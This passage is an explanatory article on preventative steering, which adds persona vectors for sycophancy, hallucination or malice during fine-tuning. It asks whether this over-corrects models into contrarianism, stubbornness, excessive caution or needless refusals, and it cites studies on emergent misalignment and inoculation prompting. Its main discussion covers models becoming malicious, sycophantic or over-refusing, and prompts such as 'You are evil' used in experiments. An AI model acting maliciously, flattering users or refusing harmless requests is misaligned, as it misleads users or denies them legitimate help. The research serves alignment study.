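# Over-correction toward opposite traits when fine-tuning is steered against a trait

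## Trait directions, steering during fine-tuning, and what over-correction means

In language model training, over-correction is a change that removes an unwanted trait but goes too far and produces the opposite fault. For example, a model that used to flatter its users starts contradicting them when they are right, or a model that used to invent facts stops answering questions it could have answered. This is a concern for a technique that researchers introduced in 2025, which steers a model's internal activity during fine-tuning so that it does not pick up traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), hallucination (presenting made-up things as fact) or malice. It is unsettled whether this leaves the model neutral or pushes it past neutral. Much of the evidence comes from related techniques, which may not behave the same way, and people mean different things by "neutral".

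### Fine-tuning and activations

A large language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using billions of numbers called weights. Developers first train the model on a vast amount of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples, usually questions paired with answers. At each step, the training procedure measures the loss, which is how badly the model predicted the next token of the example, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

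But fine-tuning on flattering answers teaches a model flattery along with the content. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small open models, without steering, on data full of sycophancy or hallucination. Trait expression rose from between 4 and 34% in the original models to between 89 and 100%.

A model's weights stay fixed while it runs, whereas its activations are the numbers it computes from the text it is given. Each token passes through a stack of layers (28 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model used in much of this research), and after each layer the model has a list $h$ of a few thousand numbers for that token. This list is a point in a space with a few thousand dimensions, and many human concepts correspond to directions in such spaces. The idea goes back to word embeddings, where, as Lambert recounts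 in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen".

### How researchers compute a trait direction

In July 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues applied this idea to character traits in *Persona Vectors*. Later work reuses their method with few changes. A strong language model turns a plain description of the trait into system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation). The model under study then answers trait-eliciting questions under two kinds of prompt. In the reproduction by Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), one prompt begins "You are an evil assistant" and continues with one of five instructions to that effect, while the other reads only "You are a helpful assistant". A second model, the judge, scores both answers for the trait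 from 0 to 100. Grant and colleagues keep a pair only if the answer under the evil prompt scores at least 50 and the other scores below 50, which removes cases where the prompt failed to bring out the trait.

They then record the activations at every layer while the model processes the surviving answers, and average over the tokens of each response, leaving out the prompt. The trait direction at layer $\ell$ is the difference of the two averages:

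$$v_\ell = \bar{h}_\ell^{\,\text{with trait}} - \bar{h}_\ell^{\,\text{without trait}}$$

Chen and colleagues compared vectors averaged over the response with versions taken from the last token of the prompt or averaged over the whole prompt, as Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) note in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*. The recipe gives one vector per layer, and researchers usually steer with the one that affects behavior most. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Tang and colleagues use layer 20 for sycophancy and layer 16 for hallucination.

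Accounts of the recipe differ on what to use for the "without" side. Lambert describes prompts that suppress the trait. Grant and colleagues use the plain helpful assistant. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does too, and extracts directions for sycophancy and hallucination by the same method. With the plain version, $v$ runs from ordinary conduct to the trait, and no response in the data shows the trait's opposite. Moving backwards along $v$ from ordinary conduct therefore leads to a region the extraction never sampled. The model there might be contrarian, very honest, or incoherent, and subtraction alone can't determine which.

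The direction $v$ also captures only part of the trait. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct under sycophantic instructions and replaced only the activations' component along $v$ with its values from a run under non-sycophantic instructions. This swap accounted for less than a third of the behavioral difference between the two runs. A trait direction is therefore useful for controlling sycophancy, but most of what the instructions change lies elsewhere in the activations.

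### Two ways to steer

The more obvious way to use the vector is to subtract it while the model writes. At the chosen layer, for each token, the developer replaces $h$ with

$$h - c\,v$$

where $c$, the steering coefficient, sets the dose. This is inference-time steering. The weights never change, and the effect stops when the subtraction stops.

Preventative steering looks backwards at first sight. During fine-tuning, the developer *adds* the unwanted trait:

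$$h + c\,v$$

and takes the vector away once training is over. Tang and colleagues give the reasoning in brief: with the vector present, the optimizer has no need to write the trait into the weights. Spelled out, it goes like this. Suppose the examples are sycophantic. An ordinary model predicts them badly, because it expects a more honest answer, and the training procedure reduces that error by making the weights more sycophantic. If the added vector has already tilted the activations towards sycophancy, much of that error is gone before training begins. The weights can then learn the rest of what the examples contain. Take the vector away and, if all went well, the tilt goes with it.

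The protection comes mostly from the vector's direction. When Grant and colleagues fine-tuned a model on malicious data using a random vector of the same length instead of the malice vector, the model still learned 98% as much malice as it would have without any defense.

A caricature with a single number per quantity shows where over-correction could come from. Let $s$ be the starting model's position along the trait direction and $d$ the position that the training examples display. Training shifts the weights by some amount $w$ until the steered model matches the examples:

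$$s + w + c = d$$

Removing the vector leaves the model at $s + w$, which equals $d - c$. With no steering ($c = 0$), the model ends up at $d$, having learned the trait in full. With a dose of $c = d - s$, it ends up back at $s$. A larger dose leaves it below $s$, because the weights have learned to counteract a vector that is no longer added. If the examples are harmless to begin with, so that $d = s$, any dose leaves the model below $s$.

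In real training, models don't match their examples exactly, and a trait is more than one number. The simple explanation about error is also only partly right. Grant and colleagues found that the malice vector makes malicious text easier to predict up to a coefficient of about 1, but harder at the larger coefficients where the defense works best. In their runs, the first problem is too little correction. Malice scored 91.7 out of 100 after undefended training, 33.3 with preventative steering at a coefficient of 2, and 2.8 at a coefficient of 9.

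A coefficient of 2 also means different things in the two operations. Following Chen and colleagues, Tang and colleagues subtracted the vector from original models, which showed little of the trait, and added it while training on data saturated with the trait. They concluded that they could not match the two methods to equal trait expression. A finding about one method can suggest what to look for in the other, but it can't replace measuring the other directly.

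### The trait score and its floor

Most of this research measures success with the same instrument that filters the answers during extraction. The fine-tuned model answers 20 open-ended questions, ten times each, and the judge (GPT-4.1-mini, in Grant and colleagues' work) rates each answer from 0 to 100 against a description of the trait. The score takes account of the judge's uncertainty. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, write it as

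$$\text{trait score} = \frac{\sum_{s=0}^{100} s\,p_s}{\sum_{s=0}^{100} p_s}$$

where $p_s$ is the probability the judge assigns to the number $s$ (here a score, and no longer a position). A judge that puts probability 0.6 on 80 and 0.2 on 60, with the rest on things that aren't numbers, yields a score of 75.

The scale measures how much of a trait is present, so a score of zero means only that the trait is absent, and very different models can score zero. An assistant that agrees with users when they are right and corrects them when they are wrong can score zero for sycophancy, and so can one that disagrees with everyone. A model that answers a request for a cake recipe with a moral lecture scores zero for malice, as does one that supplies the recipe. Scores also often have little room to fall. Grant and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 1.6 for sycophancy before any fine-tuning,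 so even if steering pushed that model into the opposite trait, its score could drop by at most 1.6 points.

The judge's instructions also let it answer "REFUSAL" instead of a number, and Su and colleagues exclude any response for which the judge puts less than a quarter of its probability on numbers. An answer that the judge confidently labels a refusal would therefore drop out of the average. A model that had started refusing half its questions could keep the same trait score, even though over-refusal is one of the faults people fear most.

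Average scores can also hide wide variation between answers. After preventative steering at a coefficient of 2, Grant and colleagues' model answered one question about conflicts between groups with responses that scored 0, 44 and 90 for malice. They picked the question for its spread, so it isn't typical, but it shows that a model with a mean score in the thirties isn't necessarily mildly malicious. A model could also, in principle, be over-corrected on some questions and under-corrected on others.

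One remedy is to test both sides of a question. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, gave an unsteered Llama-3-8B-Instruct opposite claims. The model agreed 90% of the time with a user who said that books are better than movies, which a one-sided test would count as sycophancy. But it disagreed about as often with a user who claimed the reverse, so it had a stable preference for books and was not simply deferring to the user. A two-sided test in this sense covers both cases where a behavior is a fault and cases where it is right.

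### What "neutral" can mean

The word has at least three meanings in this literature. It can mean the model's behavior before the fine-tuning in question, a trait score of zero, or appropriate behavior, such as agreeing with true claims, answering questions when the model knows the answer, and refusing harmful requests.

The starting model's behavior, a score of zero and appropriate behavior can all differ. Tang and colleagues measured 4 to 34% in unmodified models, so the starting model is not at zero. It may also be far from appropriate. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (*Don't Blame The Preferences*, 2026) tested the finished versions of three open models on mathematics and medical questions and had a simulated user push back. The models abandoned correct answers at rates between 43 and 68%. Returning such a model to its starting character would restore a serious fault. Zero is no more reliable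 as a reference point, because scores depend on the judge. When Grant and colleagues had a second judge rescore their malice results, the scores typically shifted by about 8 points, and the largest shift was nearly 32.

It therefore makes most sense to define over-correction relative to appropriate behavior, as a change that overshoots it and produces the opposite fault. By this definition, a sycophancy score below the starting model's is not by itself evidence of over-correction, since it may be an improvement. To find out, one has to look at what the model now does when the user is right.

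### Three outcomes that look alike

A steered model might stop confirming that the Earth is round for several reasons. It may have acquired the opposite trait and now tend to disagree. It may have become less likely to agree with any statement, true or false, without becoming more likely to dispute it. This is non-specific suppression, the loss of good behavior that shares a direction with the bad. Or its performance may be degrading in general.

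Breakdown is the easiest to detect, if someone checks for it. Researchers have the judge rate coherence separately, based on whether the response is well formed and fits the question. Grant and colleagues ran preventative steering at an extreme coefficient of 100 and got a model that answered ordinary questions with fragments of code. The example they print scored 0 for both malice and coherence, so the defense would have looked perfect to anyone who read only the malice score. Buchan's inference-time experiments show a similar limit at smaller coefficients. More than 88% of answers stayed valid up to a coefficient of 2, but fewer than 68% were valid at 4.

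The other two are harder to tell apart, and some cases don't fit clearly into either. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) describes a model steered strongly against sycophancy at inference time. On a basic arithmetic fact, it replied, "No, I don't have the ability to disagree or disagree with a mathematical statement." The paper calls this pattern forced contrarianism, but although the reply opens with "no", it doesn't dispute the arithmetic and barely makes sense.

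### The feared opposite of each trait

Sycophancy has more than one opposite. One is contrarianism, or disagreeing with users who are right. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) treats over-correction as disagreement with everything, including true statements, and tests for it with a mix of true and false claims. A closely related opposite is stubbornness. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes unsupported yielding, which is giving up a correct answer because the user objects without evidence, from rational updating, which is correcting a wrong answer when the evidence is real. Suppressing unsupported yielding can also suppress rational updating, which leaves the model stubborn.

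Coldness is a separate concern from contrarianism. *FIGS* (2026), which tests sycophancy in longer conversations, instructs its judge to ignore warmth, empathy and helpfulness, so that a kind answer doesn't count as a sycophantic one. Some evidence from inside models also supports separating these traits. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that inference-time steering along a direction for sycophantic agreement changed how soon a model gave in to the user but not its tendency to praise. A model might therefore become contrarian without becoming cold, or the reverse, and a single sycophancy score would not show either change.

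For hallucination, the feared opposite is excessive caution, where the model hedges every statement or declines to answer questions it could have got right. Less expectedly, steering can also affect refusal of harmful requests. Tang and colleagues found that preventative steering with the hallucination vector had a larger effect on how often models complied with such requests than on hallucination.

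For malice, over-correction means moralizing and refusing harmless requests. Refusing more often is an improvement on dangerous prompts but a fault on harmless ones. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) adjusts steering vectors so that they do not weaken a model's refusals. Its objective can strengthen refusal beyond the unsteered model's level, which risks false refusals on benign prompts, so the method needs a separate constraint to limit them.

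### Three views

One view is that preventative steering leaves the model with the character it started with, because the added vector supplies the trait during training, so the weights don't have to change to produce it. A second is that a strong enough dose trains the model past neutral, toward the opposite trait, because the weights change to counteract the vector, and that change remains after the vector is removed. A third is that the main harm is losing good behavior along with the trait because the two are so similar.

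## The view that steering returns the model to its starting character

This view follows from the reasoning behind preventative steering. If, as Lambert puts it, the vector relieves the model of the need to shift along the trait direction, removing it after training should leave the model with its starting character, plus whatever else it learned from the examples.

### The cancellation argument

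In the one-number caricature, the examples push the weights towards the trait and the vector makes training push them back, so the weights shift by

$$w = (d - s) - c$$

When the coefficient $c$ equals the gap $d - s$, the pushes cancel and the weights don't move along the trait direction, though they can still move in other directions. The steering vector is the same for every token and every question, so it can provide a general tilt towards flattery but not specific facts such as the date of an election or the right dose of a drug. The model still has to learn those through its weights, so one might hope that steering blocks the trait without stopping the model from learning the content.

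*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) gives a slightly different account, in which the added vector forces the optimizer to compensate by shifting the weights away from the trait, and this cancels the pressure from the bad data. Both descriptions fit the equation, but they suggest different models at the end of training. If the vector only removes the need for the weights to change, taking it away restores the starting model. But if the weights shift to compensate for the vector, they end up where they started only when the vector's strength happens to match the shift the bad data would otherwise cause.

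Kaczér and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence for this view. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful answers in four domains. Such training tends to make a model misbehave on unrelated questions too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The original model gave misaligned answers to 0.08% of general questions. After training on bad medical advice, the rate was 19.75%, but with a malice vector added during training it was 0.17%. For bad legal advice, steering reduced the rate from 25.29% to 1.00%. These are single runs, and the original rate was too close to zero for an overshoot to be visible. Still, the steered models ended up close to their original rates and could learn harmless tasks. They learned arithmetic with swapped operator symbols about as well as unsteered models did, and were somewhat better at answering questions in Faroese.

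Steering had a different effect in reinforcement learning, where a 3-billion-parameter model practiced math problems and learned from the grades on its own attempts. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without steering, stayed at 66% with the malice vector at a coefficient of 1, and fell to 38% at a coefficient of 5. A possible explanation is that the cancellation argument applies only when the steered model is trained to match fixed examples. A model that learns from its own attempts, written with the vector in place, has no malicious examples for the vector to offset.

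If the weights compensate for the vector, then subtracting it during training should make them learn more of the trait. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) tried this in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* while fine-tuning a Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice. Steering away from a misalignment direction raised the rate of misaligned answers from about 24% to about 50% across three training seeds, while random vectors of matching size didn't raise it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) relays their explanation that the subtraction gives the optimizer something to compensate against. I think this is good evidence for compensation, though it fits poorly with the idea that the weights simply stay put.

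Grant and colleagues found two further problems for the idea that the weights do not move. The malice vector made their malicious training text easiest to predict at a coefficient of 0.75, roughly where the pushes should cancel. Yet a model trained at a coefficient of 1 still scored 63.3 for malice, against 91.7 with no defense. They also trained a model without any vector and deleted the part of the training signal along the malice direction at every layer. After one pass through the data, the model scored 89.6, against 90.0 with the signal intact. Removing this part of the signal therefore did almost nothing by itself, presumably because the weights can learn malice in other ways. The coefficients that protect well are larger, and they reverse the training signal along the trait direction.

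### Learning new facts without learning to make things up

Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi, who worked on *Persona Vectors*, published two follow-up experiments in September 2025 that bear on what character a steered model ends up with. Tang and colleagues cite this work as the source of the recommendation to prefer preventative steering.

The first experiment tests whether teaching a model new facts also teaches it to state things it is unsure of. This might happen because a true fact the model has never seen looks much like an invented one, since it would not have said either before training. Chen and Arditi took 1,000 facts from after Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's training cutoff, rephrased each as 20 question-and-answer conversations, and fine-tuned the model on them. They then asked about each fact in a new wording, and separately measured hallucination with the usual trait score.

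Before training, the model got about 6% of the new facts right, because some were guessable. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 93% but also raised hallucination. Preventative steering, which added the hallucination vector during training at all layers with a coefficient of 1.25, kept the hallucination score at its baseline of about 20, with 79% accuracy on the new facts. Subtracting the vector at inference time needed a coefficient of 2.0 to reach the same hallucination score, and accuracy fell to 37%. Subtraction also substantially lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, while preventative steering largely preserved it.

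This is what the view predicts, and the drawback is modest. But Chen and Arditi tried a range of coefficients, and 1.25 is the one that brought the average score back to baseline. The result shows that a coefficient can restore the average for this model and this data, but not that training settles at baseline on its own. A matching average also doesn't establish that the model's character is the same, since it could be making things up in response to different questions than before.

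### What happened to the missing facts

Preventative steering lowered new-fact accuracy by 14 points. Inference-time steering also lowers accuracy, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so the facts are still in them and turning off the subtraction restores accuracy to 93%. Its losses are therefore failures to produce the answer, whether from caution or general damage. Preventative steering produces different weights, so this reasoning doesn't apply to its loss.

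The steered model may never have learned some of the facts, may have learned and then lost them, or may have retained them but avoid stating them. The last possibility is plausible on Chen and Arditi's own premise, because a vector that discourages uncertain statements could also discourage statements of newly learned facts. Their judge checked whether each answer matched the true one, so it would have counted "I'm not sure" the same as a wrong answer.

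Grant and colleagues' work suggests that failure to learn should be taken seriously as an explanation. They rewrote their malicious training data in capital letters, so that the model could learn a harmless style along with the malice. Without a defense, 99.4% of the letters in its answers were capitals. With the malice vector added, the figure was 50.8% at a coefficient of 2 and 11.5% at 3. Capital letters have nothing to do with malice, so caution is very unlikely to explain the drop. Steering can evidently block learning that is unrelated to the trait, and it may also have kept the model from learning some of the missing facts.

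The easiest way to tell these explanations apart would be to sort the failed answers into wrong ones and declined ones, then ask again with an instruction to guess. If accuracy climbs back towards 93%, the model was reluctant to answer. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reviews evidence that models can often recover lost abilities with a different prompt or a few old examples, and that simple classifiers trained on the activations can find knowledge that no longer shows in the output. Another test is to measure how quickly the model relearns the facts. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained networks on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on a version with some rules deleted. For a while the networks relearned most of the deleted rules much faster than a fresh network could learn them, but they lost that advantage after long enough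 fine-tuning. A similar test here would train the steered model briefly on 100 of the facts, without the vector, and test it on the other 900. A jump in accuracy on those 900 would point to reluctance.

Testing facts the model already knew before fine-tuning would also help. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, separate three groups: known facts in the training data, new facts in the training data, and known facts held out of it. A steered model that has grown reluctant to answer should start declining questions about the held-out facts, whereas one that merely learned less should still answer them correctly.

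Kaplan and colleagues also dispute the premise of the experiment. They count a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question the model used to get right, and in their ordinary fine-tuning runs, accuracy on held-out facts fell by about 15 points as the model learned new ones. If the cause were a habit of answering regardless of knowledge, any unfamiliar facts should lower accuracy. Instead, new facts about entities with realistic invented names caused forgetting, while even a million facts about random identifiers caused almost none. They conclude that new facts mostly interfere with similar stored ones. Forgetting is a narrower kind of error than the open-ended invention that Chen and Arditi scored, so both accounts could be right. But if interference contributed to the rise in hallucination, steering may have helped partly by making the model learn less. Kaplan and colleagues largely avoided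 the trade-off between learning and forgetting by penalizing the model for drifting from its own earlier predictions, which cut forgetting to about 2 points while the model learned nearly as many new facts.

### Steering when there is nothing to prevent

Chen and Arditi's second experiment poses a bigger problem for the view. They applied preventative steering while training the same model on data that doesn't teach the trait. One dataset held correct answers to medical questions, and the other held answers the model had written itself, which is as close as training data can get to leaving a model's traits unchanged. Without steering, neither dataset made the model more malicious, sycophantic or prone to hallucinate.

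With steering, malice stayed at its starting level of zero, sycophancy and hallucination fell from non-zero baselines to about zero, and MMLU accuracy barely changed. So on this data, preventative steering did not return the model to its starting character on two of the three traits. The caricature predicts this for harmless examples because they don't push the model toward the trait, which leaves the vector with nothing to cancel, and the weights move to counteract the vector itself.

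Whether that is bad depends on what the model does now. A hallucination score of about 20 means the starting model was making some things up, and a model that admits ignorance in those cases has improved. A less sycophantic model has also improved if it has stopped endorsing claims it should have questioned. But a model could get the same scores by answering every hard question with a disclaimer and finding fault with whatever the user says.

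The trait score can't distinguish these models, since a zero means only that the fault is absent. MMLU can't either, because a multiple-choice exam has no user whose opinion the model could wrongly reject and gives it little occasion to hedge. An earlier preliminary run by the persona-vectors team is similarly reassuring about competence but provides little evidence about manner. When trained on correct medical answers with the malice vector at a coefficient of 3.0, the model scored 72.3 on MMLU, against 72.4 for the original, and its rate of medical mistakes fell from 12% to 4%, the same drop as without steering.

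### Where training ends up

Under the caricature, the steered model should end at $d - c$, which does not depend on the starting point $s$. This prediction counts against the view more generally, and Grant and colleagues have in effect tested it. They took a model that already scored 91.7 for malice and trained it further on the same malicious data with the malice vector added. At every coefficient they tried on both models, steering lowered its score nearly as much as it had lowered the score of a model that began with no malice, with a difference of at most 2.8 points. Both models ended with about the same score. If steering preserved the starting character, the malicious model would have stayed malicious.

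Their results for other traits ended both above and below the original model's scores. Optimism rose from 77.7 to 88.7 after training on optimistic answers, but with steering at a coefficient of 2 it ended at 67.5, below the original score despite the optimistic training data. Hallucination rose from 20.4 to 99.3 after training on hallucinated answers, and was still at 86.0 with steering at a coefficient of 9. Tang and colleagues also saw only partial protection at their largest coefficient, 3, with sycophancy between 28 and 76% and hallucination between 70 and 95% across three models. The same steering changed how often the models refused harmful requests. Both teams differed from Chen and Arditi in steering a single layer rather than all of them, and in training on data full of the trait. Either difference might explain why Chen and Arditi could get hallucination back to baseline and the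 other teams couldn't.

Even if the fine-tuned model's default score matched the original model's, there would be some doubt about what its weights had learned. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) studies a related method that adds an instruction to misbehave during training in place of a vector. It reports that models trained this way on insecure code behaved well by default but were easily made to misbehave by a system prompt such as "You are evil". The malice score of Grant and colleagues' steered model also depended on the prompt. At a coefficient of 2, it was 33.3 under the system prompt used in training and 4.8 under the model's standard one.

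Along the malice direction, the steered model's activations lay 7.0 units below the starting model's, while the undefended model's lay 5.7 units above. By that internal measure, the steered model had gone past its starting point, but its answers were still far more malicious than the starting model's.

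## The view that strong steering trains the model past neutral

On this view, training adjusts the weights to counteract a strong steering vector, so the model remains shifted away from the trait after the developer removes the vector. There is good evidence that this happens inside the model, but very little that it gives the model an opposite character.

### The arithmetic of overshooting

The one-number caricature gets simpler if $D = d - s$ stands for the shift from the starting model that would fit the training examples best. If steering supplies $c$, the weights learn the rest:

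$$w = D - c$$

If the training examples have $D = 1$, then at $c = 0.5$ the weights learn a shift of 0.5, so the model picks up half the trait. At $c = 1$ they learn nothing along this axis. At $c = 2$ they learn a shift of $-1$, which moves the model as far below its starting point as unsteered training would have moved it above. Harmless examples have $D = 0$, so a coefficient of 1 also gives $-1$. The shift is negative whenever $c$ exceeds $D$, which a developer can't check without knowing how much of the trait is in the data.

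The same example also predicts what training should look like along the way. Let the loss be half the squared mismatch, $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(w + c - D)^2$. Gradient descent then pushes $w$ by an amount proportional to

$$-\frac{dL}{dw} = D - c - w$$

At the first step $w = 0$, so the push is $D - c$, which points away from the trait if $c$ exceeds $D$. The push fades to zero as $w$ approaches $D - c$. Removing the vector at that point and measuring the push from the same examples on the trained weights would give $D - w = c$. When $c$ exceeds $D$, this is a stronger push toward the trait than the same examples would exert on the starting model without the vector.

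This is a simplification, because a real model can change in thousands of directions at once. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open-weight models with persona vectors, concludes that a slider is a poor metaphor for steering traits and a map would be a better one. The arithmetic is still useful because researchers can check its predictions.

### Measuring the push during training

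Grant and colleagues, who released their paper in April 2026 and later revised it, made the most direct measurements. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,681 malicious answers that the same model had written under malicious prompts, and added the malice vector after layer 20 of 28. Before training, they ran the model on these examples and computed, for each token, the direction in which gradient descent would move the activations to reduce the loss. Call this direction $g_t = -\nabla_{h_t} L$. They then took its cosine with the malice vector $v$ and averaged over tokens:

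$$\bar{C} = \text{average over } t \text{ of } \cos(g_t, v)$$

A cosine runs from $-1$ for opposite directions to $1$ for identical ones, so a positive $\bar{C}$ means that the examples push the model toward malice. $\bar{C}$ was +0.0122 without steering and −0.0214 with the malice vector added at a coefficient of 2, so the examples then pushed the model away from malice.

Training pushes back somewhat against any added vector, and it did so even against a random vector of the same length. But the examples had not been pushing the model along that random direction, so there was nothing to reverse, and the random vector gave almost no protection against malice.

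The coefficient at which the push reverses should also be the one at which the examples are easiest to predict. Steering adds $c\,v$ to the activations at every token, so by the chain rule a small change in $c$ changes the loss by

$$\frac{dL}{dc} = -\sum_t g_t \cdot v$$

While the summed push points toward malice, the right-hand side is negative, so a little more of the vector lowers the loss. Once the push points away from malice, more of the vector raises it, so the loss is lowest where the sum crosses zero. In the malice experiment, the loss was lowest at a coefficient of 0.75, and $\bar{C}$, which weights tokens a little differently from the sum, changed sign between 0.5 and 0.75. Past the minimum, the vector makes the model predict more malice than the examples contain, and training corrects this error by moving the weights away from malice. At a coefficient of 2, the average loss per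 token was 3.97, compared with 3.70 without the vector.

The other two predictions also hold. During steered training, the cosine with the vector in place shrank from −0.0226 to −0.0040, so the push away from malice faded as the weights adjusted. With the vector removed, the cosine on the same weights grew from +0.0122 to +0.0308. The cosine measures the push's alignment but not its size, so the comparison with $c$ and $D$ is loose. Still, these results suggest that the model could pick up malice quickly if it were later trained on similar data without the vector.

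A result on Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, also favors this view's account of how steering works. When Grant and colleagues added a vector for pirate speech at a coefficient of 3 while the unmodified model was writing, the model produced practically no pirate speech (a score of 0.1). Adding the same vector at the same coefficient during training on pirate data cut the final pirate score from 95.2 to 2.5. This fits poorly with the explanation that the vector protects by supplying the trait in place of the weights, because the vector alone barely supplied it. The training push along the pirate direction reversed, as this view would predict.

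### What happens when the push is forced

A cosine of 0.01 or 0.02 is so small that it could be a by-product with no effect on what the model learns. To test this, Grant and colleagues trained without the steering vector and altered the training signal instead. At every layer and token, they forced the part of the signal along the malice direction to point away from malice. After one pass through the malicious data, the model scored 0.5 for malice, compared with 90.0 with the signal unaltered. Forcing that part toward malice gave a score of 96.1. On harmless data, forcing it toward malice raised the score from 0 to 97.7, although coherence fell to 47.5. Doing the same along a random direction made almost no difference on the malicious data.

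The direction of this small component can therefore determine whether the model becomes malicious, but it explains only part of what preventative steering does. One pass of training with the vector at a coefficient of 2 gave a malice score of 23.6. Keeping the vector but deleting the part of the training signal along the malice direction raised the score to 43.2, still far below 90.0. By the paper's calculation, at most about 8% of the change that steering makes to the training signal (by squared size) lies along the malice vector, so the one-number example describes a real part of the process but leaves out most of it.

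They also continued the forced push away from malice for three passes. The loss fell at first, then climbed from 2.03 to 7.61, and by the end the model was writing strings of disconnected words. Its average position along the malice direction moved from −22.8 to −859.8. Ordinary preventative steering at a coefficient of 2 moved it from −22.8 to −30.2, where it stabilized. The push caused by a fixed vector fades as the weights adjust, while the forced push is renewed at every step.

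A large enough coefficient overwhelms this self-correction. Steering at 100, which produced the fragments of code described earlier, left the model at −862.0, about where the forced push had left it. Both models had a coherence score of 0, so moving a model that far along the direction doesn't give it a character. If malice and some exaggerated virtue were opposite ends of one line, a model moved this far might be expected to preach.

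### Removing a trait the model already has

$D = 0$ means that the examples no longer push the model along the axis. This can happen when the data are harmless, or when a malicious model trains on malicious examples that already match how it writes.

Grant and colleagues also trained a model on moderately malicious data until it scored 34.3, then trained it again on data of the same kind. Without steering, the cosine was now −0.0039, compared with +0.0141 for the original model on the same data, so the vector had almost nothing left to cancel. Further training without steering left the score at 30.3. With the vector at a coefficient of 2, the cosine was −0.0414 and the score fell to 2.1.

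In the runs described earlier that began with a model scoring 91.7, steering lowered the final score relative to unsteered training by 8.9 points at a coefficient of 0.5, 61.0 at 2 and 88.4 at 9. Steering also reduced harmless habits. The score fell from 87.9 to 12.9 for a model trained to talk like a pirate, and from 97.8 to 25.1 for one trained to write in capitals.

I think this is the best behavioral evidence for the view, although it comes from models whose starting character was already bad. In each case, steering took the model well below its starting level, and the scale extended low enough to measure the drop. The mechanism does not depend on whether the starting level was bad, so it explains why sycophancy and hallucination fell below baseline on harmless data in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*. It also implies that steering could reduce a trait that was already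 at an appropriate level in the starting model.

Optimism comes closest to testing this view, because the starting model already scored 77.7. After steered training on optimistic answers, the score fell to 67.5, which is an overshoot in the sense that the model ended below its starting point. When the researchers instead made a model more optimistic first and then steered it in a second round of training, it ended at 72.1, again below the original. But a model that scores 67.5 is still fairly optimistic, and nothing suggests that it has become gloomy.

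### Below the starting model and still malicious

The arithmetic also roughly predicts where the malice experiment should end. If the loss is lowest at a coefficient of 0.75, then $D$ is about 0.75, so a coefficient of 2 should leave the weights at $-1.25$ and unsteered training should leave them at $+0.75$. The measured shifts fit this reasonably well, given that the arithmetic reduces a neural network to one number. They were −7.0 units with steering and +5.7 without, which are on opposite sides of the start, as predicted. The steered model also ended farther from the start, but only 1.2 times as far, compared with the predicted 1.7.

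Although the steered model was below the starting model along this direction, it scored 33.3 for malice, with 30% of its answers at 50 or more. The starting model scored 0. If malice depended only on position along this direction, the steered model should have scored 0 too. Even a coefficient of 9 left the score slightly above 0.

This is surprising, because *Persona vectors* reported that personality changes after fine-tuning correlate strongly with shifts along the relevant vectors. The correlation seems not to hold when the vector was present during training.

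A comparison with inoculation prompting, which uses prompts instead of a vector, makes the gap harder to dismiss. In the main version Grant and colleagues tested, the prompts made the examples easier to predict (a loss of 3.36) and brought the push close to zero without reversing it (+0.0023). The resulting model's activations were 2.2 units above the starting model's, while the steered model's were below. Yet it scored 31.6 for malice, almost the same as the steered model.

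A model can be below its starting point on the malice direction and still give malicious answers. One likely reason is that the direction carries only part of the trait. As the previous section described, deleting the training signal along it barely slowed the learning of malice, so the model can learn malice in other ways. For example, the eight layers after the steered one were also being trained, and they could learn to produce malicious text from activations that look harmless at layer 20.

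These averages may also miss something, because Grant and colleagues took them while the models read malicious training examples. A model's activations could differ when it writes its own answer, especially at the few points where the answer turns malicious. Averaging over all answers would further obscure any difference, since some answers were harmless and others scored 90.

The scale has no natural zero, so only differences between models are meaningful. The starting model, which is not malicious, scores −22.9. The steered model scores 7.0 units lower, so it has less of this component than the starting model, but this doesn't show that it has crossed from malice into kindness. The finding therefore supports overshoot in the model's representation of malice, while the same model's behavior is still under-corrected.

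The gap isn't peculiar to one model. Grant and colleagues repeated the malice experiment on three others, each with its own vector and a coefficient chosen for it:

| Model | Coefficient | Cosine without steering | Cosine with steering | Malice without steering | Malice with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2 | +0.0186 | −0.0233 | 90.4 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3 | +0.0112 | −0.0248 | 92.6 | 62.5 |
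| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | +0.0034 | −0.0646 | 90.9 | 55.8 |

The push reversed every time, but every model stayed substantially malicious. Llama had by far the most negative cosine and still scored higher than Qwen3-4B. Raising the steering coefficient to 9 lowered the three scores to between 12.7 and 22.8 for the Qwen models and 23.1 for Llama, but no model returned to its starting score of about zero.

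### Hallucination and sycophancy

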